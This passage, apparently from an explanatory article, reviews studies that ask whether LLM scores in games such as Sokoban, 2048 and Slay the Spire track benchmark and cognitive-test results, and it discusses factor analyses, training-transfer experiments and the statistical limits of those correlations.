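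- *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) compares word and dialogue games with tests of separate cognitive abilities. The correlations run from −0.33 to 0.98, depending on the game and the ability.

A low correlation can mean that a game tests a separate ability, but luck in the scores also lowers correlations, especially when a game has few playthroughs. Hu and colleagues left Super Mario Bros. out of their correlations because its results varied so much from run to run.

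The study of eight models found that those that did well at the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban tended to do well in mathematics and programming, while those that did well at Ace Attorney tended to do well on language tests. The study also used scores in five subjects to predict game rankings. The predictions correlated at 0.93 with the real results for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048. The Sokoban figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a formula with five weights and a constant can fit eight models closely by chance.

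Several analyses look for a common factor behind scores on many tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main factor explained about half of the variation in a more diverse set of benchmarks. The games in BALROG contributed to this main factor almost as strongly as GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A weaker second factor mostly separated Claude models from the rest.

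Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the main factor. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or developers may work on many unrelated abilities at the same time. Either would make scores rise together, so correlations can't easily distinguish them. Epoch AI takes the second factor as slight evidence that developers are working on many unrelated abilities.

Training experiments are a better way to distinguish a specific shared skill from general ability, because the researcher changes one skill and measures which others change with it. Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simplified Sokoban. Its score rose from 9.0 to 29.5 on one version of a block-stacking task and from 7.0 to 19.1 on a simulated shopping task. Its score on school arithmetic barely changed, and its score on a database programming test fell from 25.0 to 17.5. Some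 planning skill evidently carried over, but the model did not improve across the board. This is consistent with the mixed transfer between card games that Wang and colleagues found.

The evidence supports only the claim that a model far ahead of another on ordinary tests will probably also beat it at an unfamiliar game. The correlations are a poor guide for comparing models of similar strength. They are also weak evidence about long card games, since each player made only two or three decisions per match in *GENSTRAT*. GPT-6 Astra did exceptionally well at *GENSTRAT*'s short games, at Slay the Spire and at Earthborne Rangers, which fits the idea of a general ability, but one model can't establish a correlation. Establishing one would take a dozen or more models of about the same age, each playing several long games enough times that luck doesn't decide their ranking.
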